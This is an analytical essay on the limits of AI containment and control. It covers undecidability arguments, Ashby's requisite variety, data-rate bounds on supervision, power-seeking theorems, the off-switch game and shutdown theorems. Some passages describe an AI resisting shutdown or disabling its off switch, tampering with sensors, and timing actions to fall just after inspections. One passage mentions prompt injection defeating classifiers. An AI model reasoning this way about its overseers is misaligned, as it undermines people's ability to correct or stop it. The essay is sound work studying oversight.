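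Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated something like this, arguing that checkable classes of program are too restricted for the problems people most want solved, such as epidemics and climate change. They didn't show that these problems require a machine that runs arbitrary code, but commercial practice gives their argument some support. Developers already sell AI agents that write new programs and run them immediately, without the restriction that CSER relies on.

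But a machine that can run any program doesn't have to let that program do harm. A web browser runs code from strangers without first working out whether it will halt. It confines the code to a "sandbox" with no access to most of the computer, and lets the user close a page that has stopped responding. Similarly, someone who can't predict whether HaltHarm will reach its last instruction can disconnect whatever that instruction would act on. Attackers sometimes escape by exploiting flaws in particular sandboxes, but people can find and repair those flaws.

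The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious checker, one that sometimes blocks harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such checkers by calling a machine "containable" only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Programmers use cautious checkers every day. The Java compiler, for example, rejects any program that looks as though it might read a variable before giving it a value, even if the program never would. A safety checker could similarly approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety. It would reject HaltHarm even when T runs forever and HaltHarm is therefore harmless, but this would be a small loss.

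This also answers a worry that Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, raised in the Max Planck Society announcement. He said people might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. If the AI stays switched off until the checker approves it, this uncertainty delays its use but doesn't make it less safe. However, caution can make the checker much less useful. One that rejects every program is perfectly safe but useless, and one that rejects nearly every useful AI is hardly better.

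Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle in the first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). In the more careful 2021 version, they said this only of "total containment" and added that approximate methods might leave an arbitrarily small rate of error. An error rate that small would not be considered a loss of control in a product that sorts photographs.

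### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a separate argument that doesn't involve halting. Suppose an AI carries out every order literally, which he calls explicit control, and someone orders it to "Disobey!" The AI can't obey this order without disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order, so Yampolskiy concludes that it is not under full control in either case. He compares the order to the sentence "This sentence is false" and to the self-referential statement in Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

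The argument does show that no agent can obey every possible order. But a calculator displays an error when told to divide by zero, and nobody concludes that its owner has lost control of it. An AI that returned an error when told to disobey, and carried out every other order, would be extremely obedient. Yampolskiy distinguishes his paradox from orders that are merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but the difference hardly matters to the person in charge, because in both cases nothing the AI could do would count as compliance.

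Yampolskiy has a different objection to delegated control, in which the AI decides for itself what would be good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us. They might value things that people today would hate, and people today would then have to live by the wishes of strangers. This is a good objection to an AI that acts immediately on what people would want at the end of such a process. It is weaker against an AI that goes only as far as people have agreed to go, although that would no longer be delegated control in his sense.

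Yampolskiy argues more broadly that nobody has shown that advanced AI can be controlled. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. In his 2020 survey, he looked for arguments for optimism and found mostly personal opinions. A writer named Baumann put the odds of success at about 90 per cent on his own reasoning, and about 80 per cent after allowing for other people's views. Yudkowsky said he would feel relaxed if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the lack of a solution so far was only weak evidence that the problem is impossible, partly because nobody had proved it impossible either.

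Christiano seems right about the logic. Nobody proved that powered flight was possible before people built aeroplanes. But aircraft designers could learn from crashes, and Yampolskiy is thinking of a failure that nobody would survive. If he is right about the stakes, it is reasonable to ask developers for evidence of control before they build such a system. That argument puts the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't show that control is any less possible.

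### Five constraints and a ten-step proof

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control very strictly, as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She gives five reasons why nobody can have such control. She uses *incompleteness* for the order to disobey and *incomputability* for the proof about harm. *Incorrigibility* is the danger that an AI will resist correction, which depends more on its goals than on the limits of computation.

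The other two add something. *Indeterminacy* means that no list of rules captures human morality. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting pedestrians and crashing its passengers into a barrier, and moral theories differ on which it should do. This is a bigger problem for someone trying to write "do no harm" as a specification than for someone who wants a car that stops when told to.

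*Unverifiability* rests on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Haider imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good. It must design a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0. It can't examine each of its successor's future actions, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good. If the successor reasons by the same rules or stronger ones, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that proof.

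This makes it hard for an AI that redesigns itself to get a blanket guarantee, but it doesn't prevent more limited proofs, such as a proof that the successor can never send a command outside a fixed list. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* draws a related conclusion from Gödel's theorem: an AI might be perfectly safe even though no proof of its safety exists within a given formal framework. Developers who insisted on a proof would then have to build a different AI. Haider makes the fairly moderate recommendation that people give up on perfect containment and spend the money on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour.

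Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, goes further and claims that human control of a superintelligence is a contradiction in terms. His argument has ten steps, which reduce to three. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human. Anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. So if a human limited it, it wouldn't be a superintelligence.

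The argument depends on the premise about limits, which Rudnick knows is false of agents in general. For example, the parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite down on a leaf, and then grows out of the ant's body. He therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, though he admits that nobody really knows why they should be different. His main support is an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat in a fair game of chess. He argues that controlling a superintelligence would be a similar contest, except that the only rules would be the laws of physics. But under those rules a person can beat AlphaZero by unplugging it. A superintelligence might foresee such a move and prevent it, but this is a plausible prediction, not a logical truth.

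Rudnick considers two ways around his argument. Designers could give an AI a limit while it was still weak, and the AI might keep it as it improved. Or a superintelligence might agree to a limit that people asked for. He replies that neither would be "significant" control, because that requires a limit that lasts as long as the system does, and these limits could end if the AI changed its mind or a cosmic ray altered its memory. By this standard, nobody has significant control over a car, since the brakes might fail before the engine does.

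### AI systems that always halt

If developers can choose which programs to run, they can choose ones that a checker can verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), published in a journal the following year as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept Rice's theorem, but would have developers start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to prove that an arbitrary system is aligned. Every system built this way would come with a proof, and there is no limit to how many developers could build.

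Melo and colleagues are most interested in halting. A single pass through an ordinary neural network (the kind of program behind today's language models) consists of a fixed number of simple operations, so it always finishes. If the input also has a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and examine every output. This is infeasible in practice because even a 40-character message takes up 320 bits, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

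The same is true of the argument that real computers are finite. The halting problem strictly concerns machines with unlimited memory. A computer with *M* bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it is in a loop. A large enough checker could therefore always determine whether a program on that computer halts. But even one megabit of memory allows 2 to the power of one million states. Melo and colleagues add that the checker would have to be much bigger than the computer it checked, and that checking the checker would take a bigger computer still.

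They therefore propose a filter that makes prediction unnecessary. A "judge" program examines each output as the network produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the judge is correct and finishes running, no unacceptable output gets out. This doesn't establish whether a judge can keep up with a fast system.

Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece, and nothing ensures that it will produce the piece that marks the end, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent runs the model repeatedly in a larger loop, feeding the results back in. Melo and colleagues would put a counter on this loop too, to force the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that human specialists could study each one.

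They say that halting makes a system checkable but doesn't make it aligned. Even checkability requires the fixed limit on steps. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes always finishes, but nobody knows whether it would ever report "no". With a fixed limit, a system can read only so much input, so the number of cases to check is at least finite. A limit on running time also doesn't prevent harm within that time. An agent that must stop after an hour can delete a company's records in the fortieth minute, or start another program that has no time limit.

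### Trained networks and the meaning of "harm"

These replies show that people could prove things about AI systems if they built the systems for that purpose. But today's most capable systems are not built like seL4. Its designers wrote about 8,700 lines of C and needed around 200,000 lines of proof to verify them. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a large language model, and nothing in the process keeps them in a form that anyone can reason about.

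In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons. They also showed that the general problem belongs to a class for which every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The obstacle for a large model is therefore the time a check might take, rather than undecidability, since each pass through the network certainly halts. If the check took longer than a human lifetime, the people who wanted it would be no better off than if it were impossible.

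Katz and colleagues could also state what they wanted to prove in terms of distances, speeds and angles, but harm to people has no agreed formal definition. Alfonseca and colleagues represent it in their proof as a single labelled instruction. The same office email may be harmless or ruinous depending on who reads it and what they do next. Melo and colleagues call the judge the main practical difficulty in their design, because somebody has to define what it should reject.

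Existing filters show how hard this is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Classifiers meant to catch these instructions did little better than chance when the attack worked by changing the context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a fixed policy will either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. A cautious judge would block some legitimate requests, so its owner would soon be tempted to loosen it.

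The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and come to no great harm. But they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, whose behaviour may change as it learns, and they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle that doubt.

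A proof that one AI system is safe would also not protect people from other systems. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could extract the code of an AI that had been proved safe, remove the parts that keep it safe, and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply only to the original system.

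## How much must a controller know, and how fast must it act?

Even partial control of an AI system requires some minimum knowledge and speed. Cybernetics and control theory quantify that minimum for simple systems. A controller who falls short of it will fail, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Requisite variety, one of the four requirements in Chin and colleagues' definition of control, comes from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's law rests on a counting argument. Suppose a dial with 1,024 positions should point to zero, and something knocks it to a random position. The controller can see where the dial is but has only 64 responses, each of which turns it back by a fixed number of clicks.

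Each response moves different starting positions to different final positions. With 64 responses available, at most 64 starting positions can therefore lead to the same final position. Since there are 1,024 starting positions, there must be at least 1,024 ÷ 64 = 16 final positions, however the controller chooses her responses. She would need 1,024 responses to return the dial to zero every time.

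The general law uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and *n* equally likely possibilities have log₂ *n* bits. If D is the disturbance, R the controller's response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The law holds because anyone who knows which response the controller made and where the dial ended up can work out where it started. The response and the outcome together must therefore contain at least as much information as the disturbance, so H(R) + H(E) ≥ H(D). For the dial, 10 bits of disturbance minus 6 bits of response leaves at least 4 bits, or 16 outcomes. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety" (quoted by the Cybernetics Society). In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he connected the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information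 theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

The law concerns only the number of possible outcomes, not how bad they are. If the 64 responses turn the dial back by 0, 16, 32 clicks and so on, the controller can always bring it within 15 clicks of zero. If they turn it back by 0 to 63 clicks, the controller can still limit the outcomes to 16, but it can't bring a dial at position 500 below 437.

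How many responses a controller needs also depends on what she wants. Berrisford, in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, points out that people count a system's states according to what interests them about it. If the controller only wants the dial somewhere in its first quarter, four responses are enough. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI applies this kind of reasoning to war. It predicts that AI systems will make more of the tactical decisions while generals still choose where on the battlefield to send them. A reader objected that this assumes a limit on how intelligent AI can become. But if an AI became better at strategy than the generals, that alone wouldn't take the decision away from them, though it would give them a reason to hand it over.

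The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a harder problem, which is that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could never have imagined and that human concepts don't describe well. He asks how ants could have aligned humans with their interests, if they had somehow had the chance. Ants that made people promise never to step on a nest would not have thought to forbid covering it with concrete. A controller with a coarse goal needs few responses, but it still has to state the goal in terms that cover whatever the system might do.

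A controller can also reduce the disturbances instead of adding responses. If a stop confines the dial to 64 positions, 64 responses can bring it back to zero every time. Similarly, a company might let an AI agent pay only the suppliers on a list. The payment software would enforce the list on every payment, so nobody would have to keep up with the agent. But the company would miss any bargain from a supplier not on the list.

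Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term, K, for passive buffering, which weakens disturbances without any decision by the controller. The law becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K. For example, if the dial settles into the nearest of 256 notches, each group of four neighbouring positions merges into one. K is then 2 bits, and as few as four outcomes can remain.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that Ashby's law is "a limited tautology" and that people who treat it as a general truth overlook many contrary cases. He is right that the law holds only if the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. A roof is an exception, because it keeps out every pattern of rain with a single response. The law also limits stopping a machine much less than steering it. Someone who only wants a machine to stop can cut its power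 whatever it is doing, provided that the switch works and the machine hasn't already started something that will continue without it.

### Many environments at once

Adding a second dial that moves independently of the first makes steering much harder. There are now 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, combinations of starting positions, which is 20 bits of disturbance instead of 10. A controller with 64 responses in total can at best reduce these to 16,384 combined outcomes. If she can give each dial one of 64 responses at the same time, the minimum is 16 × 16 = 256. A hundred independent dials have 1,000 bits of disturbance, and a person who attends to one of them does not adjust the other 99. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system working in a hundred independent environments, even before counting any practical difficulty in reaching them all.

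The bits add up fully only if the environments are independent. If a hundred copies of an AI model make the same mistake for the same reason, one correction to the model can fix all of them. But copies that work for different companies and read different documents will also make some unrelated mistakes, which need separate responses.

### What a controller gains by looking

Ashby's law limits what a controller can achieve with a given set of responses. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar limit for what the controller knows. They compare open-loop control, which ignores the state of the system, like the boiler on a timer, with closed-loop control, which uses feedback. Their bound is

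ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

Here ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty about the system, and I(X;C) is the number of bits the controller C has learned about the system's state X. Each bit the controller learns therefore adds at most one bit to the reduction it could achieve by acting blindly. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes explicit that the open-loop term is, strictly, the most uncertainty that blind action could remove from any starting distribution.

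Their simplest example works like a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, which the controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping it blindly leaves her exactly as uncertain as before. If she looks first, she learns one bit and can make sure she leaves the switch up. If she misreads it one time in ten, she learns only about 0.53 bits, and acting on what she sees leaves the switch up 90 per cent of the time. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its final position, so she has removed exactly as much uncertainty as she gained in information.

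She wouldn't need to look at the switch if she could push it up whatever its position. This is the same exception as the roof and the power cut. Touchette and Lloyd add that reducing uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient. If a switch is jammed down, its position is certain, but that doesn't help someone who wants it up.

The bound covers a single intervention, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes. For repeated interventions, *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) derives a similar result in which only new information counts. If ten reports on an AI system all draw on the same log, a manager may learn no more from all ten than from the first.

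### When errors grow between corrections

Unlike the dial and the switch, many systems change even when the controller does nothing. Suppose the distance between a drone and its course triples at every step unless someone corrects it. A controller knows that the drone is somewhere in a strip one metre wide. One step later, the strip is three metres wide. If she then receives a message with two possible values, she can learn which half of the strip the drone is in. That half is 1.5 metres wide, so she knows the drone's position less precisely than before. After ten such steps, the strip is about 58 metres wide. Messages with three possible values would keep it at one metre, and messages with four would let her narrow it.

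A choice among three values contains log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so the controller needs more than that per step to shrink the error. Control theorists call this result the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives its general form for linear systems without noise. The minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors, with one term for each separate way an error can grow. If two independent errors each triple at every step, the minimum is about 3.17 bits per step. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends this sum to systems with several variables and a noisy channel.

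Coarse goals help less here than they did with the dial. According to the first part of that work, a controller that tolerates larger errors still needs log₂ λ bits per step, where λ is the factor by which the error grows each step. If the error triples each step, accepting an error a thousand times larger gives the controller only about six more steps before the error exceeds the new limit.

The controller doesn't have to send bits at every step. In the linear systems of *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014), the total number of bits that suffices depends on the time elapsed and the starting conditions, and a controller who sends more than enough early on can send less later. So a controller who acts only once every 50 steps needs about 79 bits each time, or roughly ten characters of ordinary text, and message length is hardly an obstacle.

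The waiting is a much bigger problem. Over 50 steps, a tripling error grows by a factor of about 7 × 10²³. If the drone starts a thousandth of a millimetre off course, it will be about 3.5 kilometres off after 20 steps and, if nothing stops it, about 76 light years off after 50. A gust of wind just after a correction has almost as long to do damage, and no earlier message could have allowed for it. Slower errors are far more forgiving:

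| Growth of the error per step | Bits needed per step | Growth over 50 steps | Bits needed every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.014 | 1.6 times | 0.7 |
| 10 per cent | 0.14 | 117 times | 6.9 |
| Doubles | 1 | 10¹⁵ times | 50 |
| Triples | 1.58 | 7 × 10²³ times | 79 |

### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, uses a similar ratio in *Control Inversion* (2025). He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her rapidly growing company. During her eight-hour day, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. In Clark's account (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the company develops well-meaning ways of routing decisions around her, because waiting for her would hold everything up. She can lose control without anyone rebelling. Aguirre thinks that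 limits on information, the difference in speed and diverging goals would together make her control "tenuous at best", and that people would be in the same position with a superintelligence.

The table suggests that this depends on what goes wrong. Suppose each step is one working day at the company, and she makes a decision every 50 steps. A budget overrun that grows by 1 per cent a day will be 64 per cent larger by her next decision, which is recoverable. A fraud that grows by 10 per cent a day will be 117 times as large. If the damage from a software fault doubles every day, the company may not survive until her next decision. The analogy is therefore strong for problems that grow quickly but weak for those that don't.

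Company boards give some support to the more hopeful view that a slow controller can still keep control. A board that meets quarterly, or about once every 60 working days, can still choose the company's direction and dismiss its chief executive. It can act this slowly because managers and accountants deal with the fast-growing problems between meetings. But those managers and accountants are people, and the board can understand, sue and replace them.

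The slow executive could also make the company wait for her answer before certain decisions, so that those errors couldn't grow while she was thinking. This would slow the company down, and Aguirre expects competition to push developers towards delegation instead. Some of the company's work can't speed up anyway. An AI system might design a factory in an hour, but the concrete would still take weeks to harden, which would give a slow executive time to object.

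Aguirre takes the point further in an essay about a loyal AI created by a potted fern. The fern has left detailed notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week. Aguirre asks whether the fern is truly in control when the AI must make so many judgements on its own. The notes matter more than the weekly question because they can guide decisions without delay. But they help only in situations that the fern foresaw or that its notes are broad enough to cover.

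### Supervisors that keep up

People could also have machines supervise other machines at machine speed. *What Success Might Look Like* tells the story of Alice, who runs a laboratory with a superintelligence whose work she can't understand in detail. She relies on Bob, a copy of the same AI, whose job is to look after her and carry out her plans.

In Ashby's terms, such supervisors give a controller more responses. Ten supervisors with 64 responses each have 60 bits between them, while one person with 64 has 6. But Alice learns only what Bob tells her about the laboratory. Since he is a copy of the system that runs it, he may miss the same mistakes, and then his reports would add little to the system's own. Alice also has to control Bob, and some of her intentions may get lost at that step too, as they do at every level of Williamson's firm. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels,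 Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled this kind of supervision and found that it succeeds less often as the gap in capability between the supervisor and the supervised system grows.

### Does a controller need a model?

A controller's knowledge may have to take the form of a model. Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate its owner's survival successfully. Their claim, if correct, may imply that people can't control an AI system too complicated for them to model.

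Their theorem proves less than the paper's title claims. It shows that, among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. Their responses therefore form a simplified copy of the system's states. For example, if a shopkeeper displays umbrellas when it rains and sunglasses when it doesn't, his display is a two-state model of the weather.

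Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the result covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. A second shopkeeper might toss a coin on rainy days to decide whether the umbrellas go on the left or the right. He would sell just as many, but his display would not depend on the weather alone. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes. Virgo and colleagues add that researchers have built many artificial agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

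They therefore prove a different theorem. They start from a set of acceptable states of an agent and its environment together, such as all those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if that set contains at least one group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent's sensors register new information. For example, an observer might interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 23°C.

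The beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation as well as on the agent, so different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the sense is weak because the beliefs may be trivial. It includes even a thick stone wall that keeps a cellar cool. The wall has only one relevant state, so an observer can attribute to it only the unchanging belief that the cellar is cool.

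Neither theorem implies that people must understand in detail how an AI system works before they can control it. They need to distinguish between situations that call for different responses, and there may be few of these if their goals are coarse. However, the 2025 theorem guarantees good regulation only from suitable starting states, so a supervisor who handles an AI system well in ordinary conditions may be unable to bring it back under control in others.

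### Opponents that adapt

Unlike a drone or a room, an AI system that pursued its goals against people's wishes might study its controllers. If it did, several assumptions behind these results would fail.

Entropy in Ashby's law describes disturbances that occur with given probabilities. With responses in steps of 16 clicks, the dial ends up 7.5 clicks from zero on average, but an opponent who knew the responses could choose disturbances that left it 15 clicks away every time. The opponent might also disable some of the responses or find a disturbance that nobody had counted.

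If an opponent could tamper with the controller's sensor, Touchette and Lloyd's bound would still hold, but she might learn far less than she thought. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful to her as one that is always right, as long as she knows which it is. But a sensor that is wrong half the time at random gives her no information, however many readings it sends, so the opponent would only need to make it unreliable.

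Virgo and colleagues assume an environment that follows fixed rules. An adaptive opponent can fit this description if its state includes everything it has learned so far. But it may be able to eventually leave every group of acceptable states, in which case it has no good regulator and the theorem doesn't apply.

The data-rate theorem assumes a fixed rate of growth, whereas an opponent can choose whichever error grows fastest. It can also choose when to start. If its controller inspects it every 50 steps, it can start just after an inspection and act for 49 steps without being inspected.

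But an opponent needs information about its controller too, and the controller can withhold some of it. Suppose she inspects at random, with a one-in-fifty chance at each step. She does the same amount of work on average, but the opponent now has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 49 steps without an inspection.

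## Would a highly capable AI let people correct it or switch it off?

An AI system would study its inspectors and act without their knowledge only if it had a reason to resist them. The usual argument that it would have one is that it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it gets back, even if it has no malice and nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

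Once the coffee arrives, that reason to resist shutdown disappears. But if the goal is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible, the reason remains because there is always more to earn. Correction raises the same problem as shutdown. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can expect to make fewer of them if people retrain it to make staples.

Other reasons can still outweigh an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on may help with some and conflict with others. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent about to cause one might have good reason to stop. We would have to know what else an agent wants, and how much, to predict whether it would resist shutdown.

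### What the power-seeking theorems assume

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid that difficulty by counting goals instead of guessing which one an AI would have. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, including shutdown, which it can never leave. Each state has a fixed reward, and the agent always takes the actions that earn it the most reward.

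Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: shut down, in the kitchen or in the garden. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, it would do best to avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent has very little power once it has shut down.

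The theorem about shutdown assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely choose perfectly, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. A more important assumption is that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally towards "most". Developers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues also acknowledge, so the share of possible goals that favour staying on isn't the probability that a real system will have such a goal.

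Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the argument to agents that learn their goals in training. They assumed, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however strange that goal is in new situations. Thorstad objects that nothing learns like this. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake just because he has never seen one, and AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. The objection seems right, so practice with shutdown requests in training should help. It is harder to say how far the lesson would carry over to a situation with much higher stakes.

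Even an agent that avoided shutdown might do so harmlessly, for instance by asking for more time. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the theorems would support a prediction of catastrophe only if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what would keep a machine from disabling its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait while she decides whether to stop it. Its goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

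Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and she always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the average value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains from the off switch because her decision gives it information it didn't have.

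But people make mistakes. If she errs with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks the good action and sometimes allows the bad one, so waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. A fixed error rate is a simplification, since the person in the original model errs mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

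The robot also becomes less willing to wait as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4 | 8 | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 7 | 9 | 18 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2 per cent |

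Whether the machine defers therefore depends on how uncertain it is about what people want and how well the person can judge its plans. A more capable machine may be less uncertain, and its plans may be harder to judge, so it may defer less. That would do little harm if its confidence were justified. But this robot would also disable the switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when people need the switch most.

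The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person. A robot that wanted only paperclips would learn nothing useful from her decision, so uncertainty about her wishes wouldn't make it wait.

Later versions of the game relax some of its other assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved it for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied people with limited rationality and again found that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either the person or the machine more information can make the machine defer less. *The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces built-in uncertainty with learned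 rewards for either asking or acting alone. Such a machine could be sure of itself and still ask, if its developers had got the rewards right.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown theorems

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set a more demanding goal, called *corrigibility*. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to add corrigibility to an agent's existing goals without affecting the rest of its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they achieved was an agent that had no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

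In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the problem to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is hard. One concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. This agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

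Only an agent with no preference about whether it is shut down is safe, and such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*. Preferences are complete, roughly, if whenever the agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. For example, if an agent that values paperclips is exactly indifferent between shutting down tonight and working until Friday, the chance to make one more paperclip by Friday gives it a reason to stay on.

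Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing, but once he asks, it prefers to drop it. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. This might be because it cares about doing what people ask, or because it takes the request as a sign that something is about to go badly wrong.

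An AI that takes a shutdown request as a warning is reasoning as in the off-switch game, and this reasoning leads it to comply only while it respects the judgement of the person asking. Caring about obedience for its own sake would be a sturdier reason to comply, but Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an AI to do so. Whether an AI is resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An assistant is resisting if it stays on by manipulating its user, but not if it stays on because its user is pleased with it.

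Thorstad answers that an agent can be less than perfectly obedient without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that developers will produce an agent that indifferent. The comparison with a dog is less reassuring, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and have no such record with highly capable AI.

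### An agent that doesn't care how long it runs

Thornley's own solution is to give up complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefers mint with the chips to mint without. Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer making ten paperclips before a shutdown tonight to making five. But it would have no preference between making five before a shutdown tonight and a million before a shutdown next year, which in his terms means it would choose between them at random.

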